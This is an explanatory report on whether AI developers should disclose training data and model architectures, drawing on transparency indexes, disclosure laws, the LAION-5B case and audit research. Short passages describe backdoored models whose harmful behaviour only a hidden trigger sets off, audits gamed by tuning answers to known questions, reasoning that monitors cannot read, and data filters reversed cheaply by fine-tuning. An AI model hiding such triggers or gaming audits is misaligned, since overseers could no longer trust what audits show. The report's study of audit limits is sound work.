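# When AI developers should disclose proprietary training data and model architectures

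## What developers keep secret and how secrecy became usual

A large language model is a program that writes text and, increasingly, code. Its developer builds it by adjusting billions of internal numbers to fit an enormous collection of examples, called the training data. What the model can do depends largely on this data and on the architecture, which is the design of the network that learns from it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other developers of the most capable models publish little about either. Writers who suspect that a company copied their books want to know more, as do safety researchers, regulators and business customers. The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The companies argue that the details are trade secrets and that some of them would help people with bad intentions.

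Disclosures about training data and architecture vary widely in detail. A developer can describe its training data only as "publicly available text" or release many terabytes of files. It can describe its architecture in one word or publish a specification detailed enough for a rival to build the same network.

### Where data enter a model

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. The developer gathers web pages, books, code and reference works, cuts them into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes many choices at this stage that a competitor could not learn from a list of sources. OpenAI took 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and filtered it down to 570 gigabytes. It added Wikipedia, a set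 of pages found by following links, and two collections of books, and used these smaller sources more often than their size would warrant. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

A pretrained model continues text but does not yet answer questions reliably, so its developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. For ChatGPT, OpenAI combined an earlier set of instructions and answers with whole conversations in which people wrote both the user's and the AI's parts, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

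In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers that are scored, and training adjusts its weights (the internal numbers) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or code runs. The training data at this stage consist more of tasks and scoring rules than of documents. Synthetic data, meaning examples written by another model, can be used at any stage.

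In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ask developers about six sources of data: existing public datasets, the developer's own web crawling, user activity in its products, licensed collections, new material that people are paid to produce, and model outputs. They also observe that reinforcement learning has shifted attention away from pretraining on the internet. A company could therefore describe its web text honestly and at length but still leave out the data that most distinguish its model.

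### What "architecture" covers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which each layer compares the tokens of the input with one another. They differ in the number and width of their layers, which tokens each layer compares, the longest input they accept, and whether they use all of their parameters (weights) or only a selected subset to process each token.

GPT-3 had 96 layers with a width of 12,288, which is enough to work out its size. In this design, the number of parameters in a layer is about 12 times the square of its width, so the total is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion, close to the 175 billion that OpenAI stated. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took roughly 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities (model size, amount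 of training data and computing power) can estimate the third, which is one reason Google gave Wan and colleagues for withholding its compute figures.

Architecture also includes the form in which a model reasons. Many current models work through a hard problem before they answer, usually in text. The developer can read this text and may or may not show it to users. A network could instead carry its intermediate steps forward as internal numbers that no person can read directly. Someone who hopes to monitor a model's reasoning will care more about which form it takes than about the parameter count.

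It has also become less clear what counts as "the model." Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, point out that OpenAI's documentation presents GPT-5 as a system made up of a fast model, a slower one for deeper reasoning, and a router that picks between them for each request. GPT-5 therefore has no single size, and a full account of its architecture would have to include the router.

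### Why the law of trade secrets fits

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) reduces the legal definition of a trade secret to two requirements, which vary somewhat between jurisdictions. The information must be secret, meaning that the public does not know it and the firm protects it, for instance through security measures and confidentiality agreements. It must also have commercial value because it is secret, and that value would fall if a competitor learned it.

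Virtually any information can qualify as a trade secret. Hattingh's list for AI companies includes architecture, training data, computing power, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a certain capability may qualify. A company's choice of web pages, its filters and the proportions in which it mixes its sources can be secret even if anyone can read the pages. These choices also cost money to work out. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pretraining run.

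Patents and copyright suit AI companies badly. A patent gives an exclusive right for about twenty years, but the applicant has to publish how the invention works, and would struggle to prove that a rival had used a patented training method inside the rival's data centre. Copyright protects expression, such as the source code of a training program, but not the underlying ideas, such as the design of a layer or the decision to train a model on Wikipedia three times. Other people also own the copyright in much of the training text.

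Trade secrecy requires no registration and has no fixed term, but it lasts only as long as the information stays secret. A rival who arrives at the same design independently owes nothing, and publication ends the protection permanently. Anyone may now use the table of layer sizes in the GPT-3 paper, for example. Disclosure is therefore more serious for a company that relies on secrecy, which would give up the asset itself, than for one that relies on patents, which has already published.

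Firms can also easily claim that information is a trade secret. As Hattingh notes, whether it qualifies often becomes certain only when someone argues the question in court, and until then a firm has every incentive to treat doubtful information as protected. For 27 of the 100 items that Wan and colleagues asked about, Anthropic said the information was proprietary. Each of these claims may be correct, but nobody has tested them.

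### Degrees of disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts data disclosures by what the recipient gets. It has two levels, documents about the data and access to the data themselves, and subdivides each. The paper offers no such scale for architecture, so this report created the one in the right-hand column of the table to match, and it has no legal force.

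| Level | Training data, after Shen and colleagues | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Description of the data: size, sources, processing, presence of personal or copyrighted material | Family and headline size: "a transformer", perhaps with a parameter count |
| 1b | Description of the supply chain: collection, consent, licences, vendors, pay of data workers | Lineage: the earlier models from which the developer derived this one |
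| 2a | Membership check: a yes or no on whether a given item is in the data | Answer to one set question, such as whether the model reasons in readable text |
| 2b | Sample: part of the data, or the instructions that generated it | Partial specification: number and width of layers, pattern of attention |
| 2c | Full access to the data for one or more stages | Full specification: all that an engineer needs to build the same network, still without its weights |

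A higher level of disclosure demands more of the developer but does not serve every purpose better. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book can find out from a membership check, but probably not from a sample of a thousand documents. Full access does not include everything at the lower levels either. According to Shen and colleagues, it includes the description of the data, the membership check and the sample, but they do not list the supply chain. The files will not show whether anyone consented or what the people who labelled them earned.

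The levels also differ in how easily an outsider can check them, and descriptions are the hardest to check. A model can retain a passage without reproducing it, so failing to extract a book from a model proves little about whether the developer used it, and questioning the model will not reveal the terms of a licence. Shen and colleagues expect that challenges to false supply-chain statements may have to begin with complaints from workers, vendors or consumers who know the facts. A membership check works well for a long, unusual document but badly for a short passage that appears on many sites.

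Outsiders who receive samples of the training data, or full access to it, need to check whether the developer trained on those files and whether it left anything out. Statistical tests can help with the first check, because a model tends to assign a higher likelihood to text it was trained on. The second is very difficult unless the outsiders already suspect which documents are missing.

### From the GPT-3 paper to the system card

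In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3 in about as much detail as a university laboratory might have. The paper lists the layers, width and learning rate for each of eight model sizes, and its disclosure of architecture came close to the top of the scale. It also gives every dataset's token count and share of the training mix, but it describes two of the five datasets, Books1 and Books2, only as "internet-based books corpora", so a reader cannot tell which books they contained.

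OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed little about the model's training data or architecture. It described GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style" model pretrained on public and licensed data, then trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size and other architectural details, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it would share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

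OpenAI did disclose a few facts about the training data without which readers would have misjudged the test results. It said it had included part of a well-known set of school mathematics problems in pretraining and had accidentally included parts of another test collection.

After GPT-4, other kinds of document largely replaced the research paper. Afridi and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's publications from GPT-3 to GPT-5 and found product announcements, web pages that list a model's input limits and recommended uses, and system cards, which accompany a release and report mainly on safety tests and safeguards. They conclude that as people found more practical uses for the models, OpenAI shared less of the detail that researchers need. Their review covered only OpenAI, but the same thing has happened elsewhere. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2, but Wan and colleagues found none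 for Llama 4.

Companies now write much less about how they make a model, but much more about how it behaves. In the 2025 index, OpenAI's o3 model earned none of the available points for model information or for the properties of its data, but it earned 60 per cent of those for risks and 80 per cent of those for safeguards built into the model.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, begun in 2023 by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the main attempt to measure how much AI developers disclose. "Foundation model" is roughly what the EU AI Act means by a general-purpose AI model. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company receives a point for each one on which it has published enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after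 release.

The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them. Seven prepared their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, and these exchanges raised the average score by nearly ten points.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored highest in 2025, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

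Neither the rise nor the fall is a reliable measure of how much companies' transparency changed. In 2024 the team began asking companies to submit reports, and companies used them to disclose new information on about 17 indicators each. For 2025 the team rewrote the questions. Fifty-five indicators were new, only nine carried over unchanged, and many of the revised ones set a stricter standard. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same warning about the drop. The set of companies also changed, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share agreeing to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

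Still, some of the decline comes from developers disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stated in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named its compute provider in 2024 but not in 2025. The index cannot show how much of the 17-point drop comes from such reversals and how much from harder questions.

The results for a single year are more reliable, and the scores for data are low. Companies earned on average 31 per cent of the points for disclosing how they acquired data and 15 per cent of those for disclosing its properties, such as size and mix of languages. Eight of the thirteen earned no points on properties. Only IBM named the sources it licenses. The average for basic information about the model, including its architecture, was 38 per cent. Five companies described their architecture in detail, while Amazon, Google, Midjourney,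 Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for all basic model information.

Wan and colleagues note that IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. They infer that secrecy is largely a company's own choice, since the market doesn't force it on everyone. The inference is sound but limited. IBM sells to businesses that ask for assurances about these resources, and it is not competing to have the most capable model, so it probably loses less by publishing than OpenAI or Google would. The developers of the models with the highest outside estimates of training compute also disclose the least about compute.

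A point in the index shows only that a company has made a statement, not that the statement is true. Scores also partly reflect effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the team had to compile.

### Open weights are not open data

A developer releases open weights when it lets anyone download the model's learned numbers and run it. This necessarily reveals much of the architecture, because software can't run the model without a description of how many layers there are and how they connect. The training data don't come with the weights, and although the data shaped the weights, nobody can recover a list of the training documents from them.

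DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all released the weights of the models scored in the index. Each earned 75 per cent of the points for model information but 20 per cent of those for data properties. Their total scores were 32, 26 and 31, compared with 72 for Writer, which keeps its weights closed.

*What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) looked more closely at models of this kind. It scored 41 releases from 17 model families on the 24 of the index's indicators that bear on pretraining. Twenty-seven releases had open weights and little else. For the other fourteen, the developers had also released training code and either the data or enough information to reproduce the work. The average score was 8.90 out of 24, with 5.19 for the open-weight group and 16.07 for the fuller group. Every release in the fuller group scored higher than every release in the open-weight group. Islam and Zaman note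 that part of this gap follows from the definitions, because access to code and data determined both a release's group and some of its points.

In 24 comparisons of successive models within a family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed level seven times. In total, later releases lost 38 points and gained 28. DeepSeek's six entries scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3. Even when the total stayed the same, the points behind it could change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from one of the most open families, both scored 17, but the newer model had gained three points and lost three, including the one for the compute used in its final training run.

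A later model lost a point if its developer kept the same method but did not say so in the new report, so a lost point does not necessarily mean that the developer decided to conceal something. An AI model did the first round of coding and the two authors then checked it one after the other, so there is no independent measure of how consistent the scoring was. The sample also leans towards better-documented models, because inclusion normally required a technical report, and it contains no closed models. The audit therefore cannot show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has become more secretive about pretraining, but it does show that other developers have become more secretive despite releasing weights.

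Developers stated the amount of data to the required standard for 37 of the 41 releases, but gave the mix of languages for only two and the mix of subject areas for only three. They did not give the language mix for any of the fourteen most open releases, though an outsider who obtains the corpus can measure it. Outsiders cannot do this for Llama 3.1 or Qwen 3, whose corpora are not available.

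## What outsiders need to know, and for which purpose

A company with Swahili-speaking customers has good reason to ask about the mix of languages in Llama 3.1's training data, but that figure would not help a novelist who suspects that Meta copied her book. General arguments for transparency tend to leave out this difference in what outsiders need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists data acquisition among the subjects on which outsiders know too little, and argues that more openness can improve accountability, competition and public trust. That may well be right, but it does not establish which facts a legislator should ask for.

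*Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), by the advocacy group Open Future, matches facts about training data to the people who would use them. Publishers want to know which websites a developer crawled and whether it respected requests to opt out. Users of an email service want to know whether its owner trained on their messages. Anti-discrimination bodies could use information about the diversity of the sources, and a start-up could learn where to look for good data to license. A single public summary of training data would not serve several of these groups, even the detailed one that Open Future was campaigning for and hoped would serve them all.

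### The specification gap

Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the distance between what a transparency law is meant to achieve and what it makes developers disclose. They listed the aims that lawmakers and researchers give for opening up training data, worked out the least disclosure that would serve each, and compared the result with the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and California's AB 2013. The laws mostly require developers to describe their data, but several of the aims need access to the data or a membership check, which tests whether a particular item is in it. No policy that Shen and colleagues examined requires developers to offer membership checks.

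| Purpose | Least disclosure that serves it | What the EU AI Act or AB 2013 makes public |
|---|---|---|
| Learning whether a developer used a particular work | Membership check (2a) | Whether the data include any copyrighted material |
| Learning whether the developer had a licence | Description of the supply chain (1b) | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
| Learning whether one's own personal data are included | Membership check (2a) | Whether the data include any personal information |
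| Choosing a product that does not use personal data | Description of the data (1a) | The same statement, which is enough here |
| Judging whether the data represent a population | Large random sample (2b) or full access (2c) | A description of the sources |
| Knowing whether test questions were in the training data | The developer's own account (1a), or a membership check (2a) | No statement about test questions |
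| Knowing how data workers were paid | Description of the supply chain (1b) | No statement about pay |
| Judging whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge | Description of what the developer filtered out and how it tested the result (1a), plus tests of the model | A general account of cleaning and filtering |
| Independent safety assessment | Working access to the model, then documents and data that bear on any fault | Very little that an assessor could use |

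The first seven rows condense the table by Shen and colleagues. That table does not cover dangerous knowledge or safety assessment, so the last two rows draw on the filtering and auditing research discussed below.

Of the purposes listed, only judging whether the data represent a population may require full access to the data, and even then a large random sample could be enough. None of the purposes requires knowing details of the architecture, such as how many layers a model has.

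### A novelist and her book

Suppose the novelist starts with the statement a developer publishes under AB 2013, which discloses that the training data include copyrighted material. She learns nothing from this about her own book, because the same is true of almost every large language model. Copyright arises as soon as someone writes a text, so any large collection of books or web pages contains copyrighted material.

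A list of sources may help more, because if the developer names a public collection of books, she can search it herself. OpenAI described the books behind GPT-3 too vaguely for such a search.

She might then try to get the model to reproduce the book. Failure would prove little, and even a perfect quotation can mislead her. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models completed passages word for word that were not in their training data, apparently by combining fragments of other texts.

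A membership check, which searches the developer's data for the book, would settle whether the developer used it. The check should report how much of the book matched, not just whether anything did, because an online review may quote three sentences but will not contain forty consecutive pages. The search also has to tolerate small differences, since scanned copies contain errors. A translation shares hardly any wording with the original and would need a separate search. The request should cover the data the developer collected as well as the data it trained on, because it may have downloaded the book and discarded it before training.

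A positive answer does not tell her where the developer got the copy. Her publisher may have licensed the book without telling her, or the developer may have taken it from a pirate site. To find out, she needs only the part of the supply-chain description that covers her book. Whether the developer acted lawfully is a separate question. As Shen and colleagues point out, transparency will not protect her if courts decide that training on copyrighted work is fair use (the American rule that permits some copying without a licence). But she would at least know whether there is anything to sue or negotiate over.

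She needs to know how much of one book matched and how the developer obtained it. She does not need the titles of other people's books, the proportions in which the developer mixed its sources, or any sample of the data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that membership checks may reveal something about the developer's training methods. A rival that could submit unlimited queries might also work out which titles are in the collection. A developer could reduce that risk by answering only people who can show that they own the work. She would also want some assurance that a "no" was true, which would have to come from somebody with access to the data.

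The same problem is harder to solve for privacy. The GDPR gives people rights to see and erase data about themselves, but they cannot easily use these rights without knowing who holds the data. A general statement that the training data include personal information helps someone who wants to avoid such products altogether, but not someone who wants to know whether the data include her medical history. Checking whether her name appears would not help much either if thousands of people share it. She would have to search for something distinctive, such as an email address or the exact text of a post, and would have to give it to the developer to do so.

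### What inspection found in LAION-5B

In 2023 outsiders found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a training dataset whose description had not revealed them. LAION-5B is an index of links and captions for billions of online images. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, had published it, and the developers of Stable Diffusion and other image generators had trained on it. According to Fortune (2023), the inquiry began when a researcher who had viewed keywords in a public dataset suspected that it contained such material, and David Thiel of Stanford received a tip.

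Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how investigators identified suspected abuse images without viewing abuse content. They relied mainly on tools such as PhotoDNA, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with databases of known abuse material. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. Matching finds only images that someone has already catalogued, so the true number may be higher.

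The finding showed that developers had trained some image generators on a dataset containing images of child sexual abuse. Until then, many specialists had mistakenly believed that the models produced abusive images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children, as another report in Fortune (2023) explains. LAION withdrew the dataset and re-released it the following year with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

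A description of the dataset would not have led to this result, because LAION said that it used "rigorous filters" against illegal content and readers would have had no reason to doubt it. A sample would probably not have led to it either. Even if the dataset had held only two billion images, fewer than two in a million would have been suspected items, and about 98 per cent of random samples of ten thousand images would have contained none.

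However, publication to everyone was not strictly necessary. A child protection organisation could compare a closed dataset with a list of known images, which is a large-scale membership check, without the developer publishing anything. Publication also made the problem harder to fix. The Stanford investigators note that an open dataset is difficult to clean when no central body hosts the images, and anyone who had downloaded the old index could keep it. Yet a researcher first suspected the problem while browsing the keywords. Open access allows this kind of discovery, whereas a membership check only finds problems that somebody has already thought to look for.

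Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) treats the discovery as an extreme example of developers' failure to keep or share clear records of their training data. The case is not direct evidence about closed datasets, which may be better or worse.

### Whether the model has seen the test

Developers advertise their models with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the questions and answers were in the training data, a model may score well because it has memorised them, and the score is then weak evidence of how it will handle new problems. Researchers call this contamination, or train-test overlap.

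Twelve of the thirteen companies in the 2025 transparency index published evaluations of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. Wan and colleagues found that no company, including IBM, the highest scorer, adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

Developers need to disclose little. They can search their training data for each benchmark's questions and publish the share they find. Outsiders who do not trust the figure could ask for a test of whether particular questions were in the training data, although such tests work less well for short questions than for a novel. Trade secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding this information, because a rival who learns that a popular mathematics test turned up in a web crawl learns almost nothing about how to build a better model. OpenAI's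 statement about overlap in the GPT-4 report, although incomplete, did the company no obvious harm.

Testers can also avoid the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private. This protects future results but does not help a customer decide how much to trust a score a company has already published on a public benchmark.

### Dangerous knowledge

The case for disclosing training data to people who assess serious risks depends on whether the choice of data changes what a model can do. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text related to biological threats. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying whether they filtered the data first.

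The strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, which was 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents. A more selective version, used in the final phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a second program that checked whether they were hazardous. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

The researchers then tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models could not compare a list of possible answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance. They performed about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant kind of text, filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training.

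So the composition of training data can affect risk. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt, and a model with a search tool might find it online. The models were also small by current standards, and the questions measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to help with an attack.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) is less reassuring about how long the protection lasts. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, and removed all viral proteins from the data for some of them. One test compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest models to the largest, rank correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered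 models but by only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, the two groups improved almost equally.

Maiwald and colleagues used fine-tuning to restore the performance their largest model had lost to filtering, at a cost of $47 to $79 in computing time. They estimate that reversing the filter in the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost less than $100. An attacker would also need suitable data and the knowledge to fine-tune a model, which may be a greater obstacle than the cost.

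The filter's effect also varied across virus families. One family accounted for most of the loss in the largest model, while for some others the filter barely changed the predictions about mutations. Someone who read only that the developer had removed all viral proteins would have expected a much more consistent result.

An assessor needs to know which subjects the developer filtered from its training data, at which stages of training, how much it removed, and how the model then performed compared with an unfiltered one. A statement that the developer filtered its data is not enough. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers of frontier models had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged whether it worked. Developers can provide these details in a written description. The assessor does not normally need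 the removed documents, and publishing them could give an attacker the material to reverse the filtering.

### What auditors miss when they can only ask questions

An independent safety assessor wants to know whether a model could do serious harm and whether its safeguards would hold. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reported that most outside auditors of leading models had only black-box access at the time, meaning they could send prompts and read the replies. White-box access would also let them examine the model's weights and internal activity and fine-tune it. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" for access to what surrounds the model, including its training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

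One weakness of black-box auditing is that auditors cannot try every possible prompt. A model may have a backdoor, meaning a harmful behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, and an auditor who does not happen to type the trigger will miss it.

The auditor also cannot separate the parts of a system. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, either the model itself declined or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference matters a great deal if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter.

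The choice of questions can also distort the results, and a developer that knows the questions in advance can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Even a widely used test can be a poor measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer in their biology benchmark would score 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing randomly among the four options. They had to remove many questions before using it.

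The filtering experiments show what further access adds. On black-box tests, models trained on filtered data and models with a safeguard added after training performed about equally well. When the researchers fine-tuned both on ordinary encyclopedia text, the added safeguard quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. An auditor with permission to fine-tune could discover this difference without seeing any of the training data.

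White-box access does not replace information about the data, though. It may reveal that a model has a dangerous ability but not which training documents produced it, and the developer needs to know that to avoid repeating the mistake. It would be sensible to give the assessor working access to the model first, and then the documents and parts of the data relevant to any faults found. The assessor also needs to know what components the system has and what form its reasoning takes, but will seldom need details of the architecture such as the exact width of its layers.

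Casper and colleagues argue persuasively that black-box auditors can miss important problems. But they reviewed other people's research rather than running a trial in which teams with different access examined the same models, so a regulator cannot learn from their paper how many more faults a given degree of access would uncover.

### The case for testing the product instead

People who oppose mandatory disclosure can reply that a regulator should care about what a product does. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare AI audits with the regulation of cars in the United States, where government agencies enforce safety standards and check manufacturers' claims about fuel economy. They regard black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit and see several advantages in it. The evidence indisputably describes the system because it comes from the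 system itself. The same test works on models with different designs and can still be used after a developer retrains a model. Black-box access also costs less than deeper inspection and does not expose proprietary data.

Cen and Alur would grant further access when a particular question requires it. They propose treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that a hiring tool complies with the law, and decides how much risk of a wrong verdict is acceptable. The auditor can then work out what evidence would overturn the presumption, and so what access is needed. Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary.

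This argument is strongest for bias. An auditor needs all of the training data, or a large sample, to judge whether they represent a population. But Shen and colleagues themselves observe that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer can give extra weight to examples from an underrepresented group, or can introduce bias later. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for unequal effects on different groups before their first use and every year after that, with a public summary. The auditor can do this without seeing the training data. Casper and colleagues warn that a system may pass a simple statistical test and still reason in a biased way, but the natural remedy is a better test or a look inside the model. Training data become useful mainly when someone has to find out why a tool failed.

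The comparison with cars works less well for a model's dangerous abilities. Engineers broadly agree on how to crash-test a car, but nobody has a comparably settled test for whether a model could help a skilled person build a weapon. Assessors therefore have more reason to look at several kinds of evidence together.

### When disclosure changes nothing

Another objection is that disclosure often fails even when companies comply. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that most people find the large volume of mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. Shen and colleagues apply this criticism to AI and use the term "impact gap" for the distance between publishing information and changing anyone's behavior.

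They give three reasons why disclosure may not protect consumers. First, readers may not understand what they receive. American home buyers can face fifty different disclosure forms, which do little to protect them from predatory loans. Second, even readers who understand may have no alternative. If every good model has learned from copyrighted news articles, a customer who objects can only go without one. Third, companies may comply in ways that defeat the purpose. After American law required food labels to mention sesame, more products were reported to contain it, because declaring too much was less risky for a company than declaring too little. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of sources in no useful order, or declare that its data may contain every category of sensitive information.

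These objections are serious against long public summaries addressed to consumers, but weaker against disclosure to specialists, who can read a technical document and explain it to others. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for such intermediaries, including journalists, academics and non-profit organisations. The LAION case supports this recommendation. A few researchers read the index and their findings led LAION to correct it, so ordinary users of image generators never needed to read it themselves.

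Both objections are weakest against disclosure for copyright and individual privacy. The novelist wants to know whether the developer used her book, and a performance standard cannot show that because it tests only how the model behaves. She does not have to interpret a long document to get her answer, and she can act on it if the law gives her a claim. The objections are also weak against disclosure for finding illegal images, because the organisations that hold the databases know what to look for and whom to tell.

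The pay of data workers is another aspect of a developer's conduct that testing cannot reveal. Disclosing it will help only if a regulator, a union or a large customer is prepared to use the information, because few individual users are likely to change products over it.

Private tests can replace part of the disclosure needed to check for benchmark contamination. Publishing a figure for the overlap between training data and benchmarks still seems worthwhile, because it takes little effort and the people who compare models for a living would read it. For dangerous knowledge and safety assessment, testing should come first, and a description of the filtering should help the assessor decide which tests to run and how long to expect a safeguard to last. This is a much stronger reason to inform a few competent assessors than to publish the details to everyone.

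Public descriptions meant to help consumers choose between models are the least useful. A person who learns that a chatbot's training data include "publicly available online content" will probably keep using it, because the same is true of nearly all its competitors.

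## Testing the claim that disclosure would do harm

Releasing a fact about a model may do harm even when someone, like the novelist, has a good use for it. Developers and defenders of their secrecy point to six kinds of harm: rivals catch up, imitators copy the model cheaply, attackers learn its weak points, people lose their privacy, copyright owners sue, and small firms pay for compliance they cannot afford. Anthropic gave "proprietary" as its reason for 27 items in the transparency index, and the word could refer to several of these harms at once. The evidence for the harms is uneven, and most of them apply to only some of the facts that developers withhold.

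### Rivals with the same resources

A developer spends money finding out which data and designs work. A rival that can read the findings avoids that expense and can charge less, so a developer that expects this has less reason to do the research. xAI has made a version of this argument in court against California's AB 2013. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) accepts that trade secrecy helps developers recover what they invest, but adds that where innovation would happen anyway, trade secrecy cannot justify withholding information the public needs to hold a company to account. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on how much of a leading developer's advantage comes from things a rival could read in a document.

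*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to measure this using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its regression divides each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability, into four parts: the computing power spent on training, progress shared by all developers, a fixed advantage for each developer, and a remainder for the individual model. The fixed advantage is the paper's measure of a developer's "secret sauce". It includes better data and training methods, but also good engineering, which a rival would not gain from any document.

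Computing power accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the highest-scoring models. In the regression, ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of the score (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers). Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period, which adds about 2.9 to the log-odds. Shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, which adds about 0.7.

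A firm without enormous computing power therefore could not use OpenAI's recipe to build a model as good as OpenAI's best. The recipe would still have value to Google or Anthropic, which can buy the computing power too, and among firms with similar resources the remaining 10 to 20 per cent may decide who has the best model. The regression also understates the effect of some secrets, because a method that a company used for one model and not for others would show up in the remainder. These remainders are large. Even within one developer's range, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The compute figures for closed models must rest on outside estimates, and the data end in March 2025, so they cover little of the recent work on reinforcement learning.

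On this evidence, a leading developer has a believable case for hiding the exact methods behind its current model from its closest competitors. The case for hiding a list of the kinds of sources it used is much weaker, because that list would save a competitor very little work.

### Imitators with less money

Methods count for more below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed by the smallest model from a major developer to reach a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold over the period. With smaller developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold. Company-specific methods contributed about as much to such gains as shared progress did. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Some of Microsoft's lead could come from training on material that resembles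 the test, which the regression cannot detect, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap.

The recipe for a small, efficient model could thus be very valuable to someone with a modest budget. A developer that publishes the recipe cannot choose who uses it. Its use by a start-up would hurt the developer but help nearly everyone else, while its use by someone who wants a capable model without safeguards would give both the developer and the public reason to worry.

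Two things limit what imitators would gain from disclosure. First, *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of how transparency affects the security of language models, notes that open data and training code make it easier to build a model, but that many smaller players still could not pay for the chips and data centres. Second, imitators can already send a strong model many questions and train their own on its answers, which engineers call distillation and which requires no disclosure. A developer that sells access to its model already runs that risk, so it has to explain what disclosing a given document would add.

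### How secret the facts are

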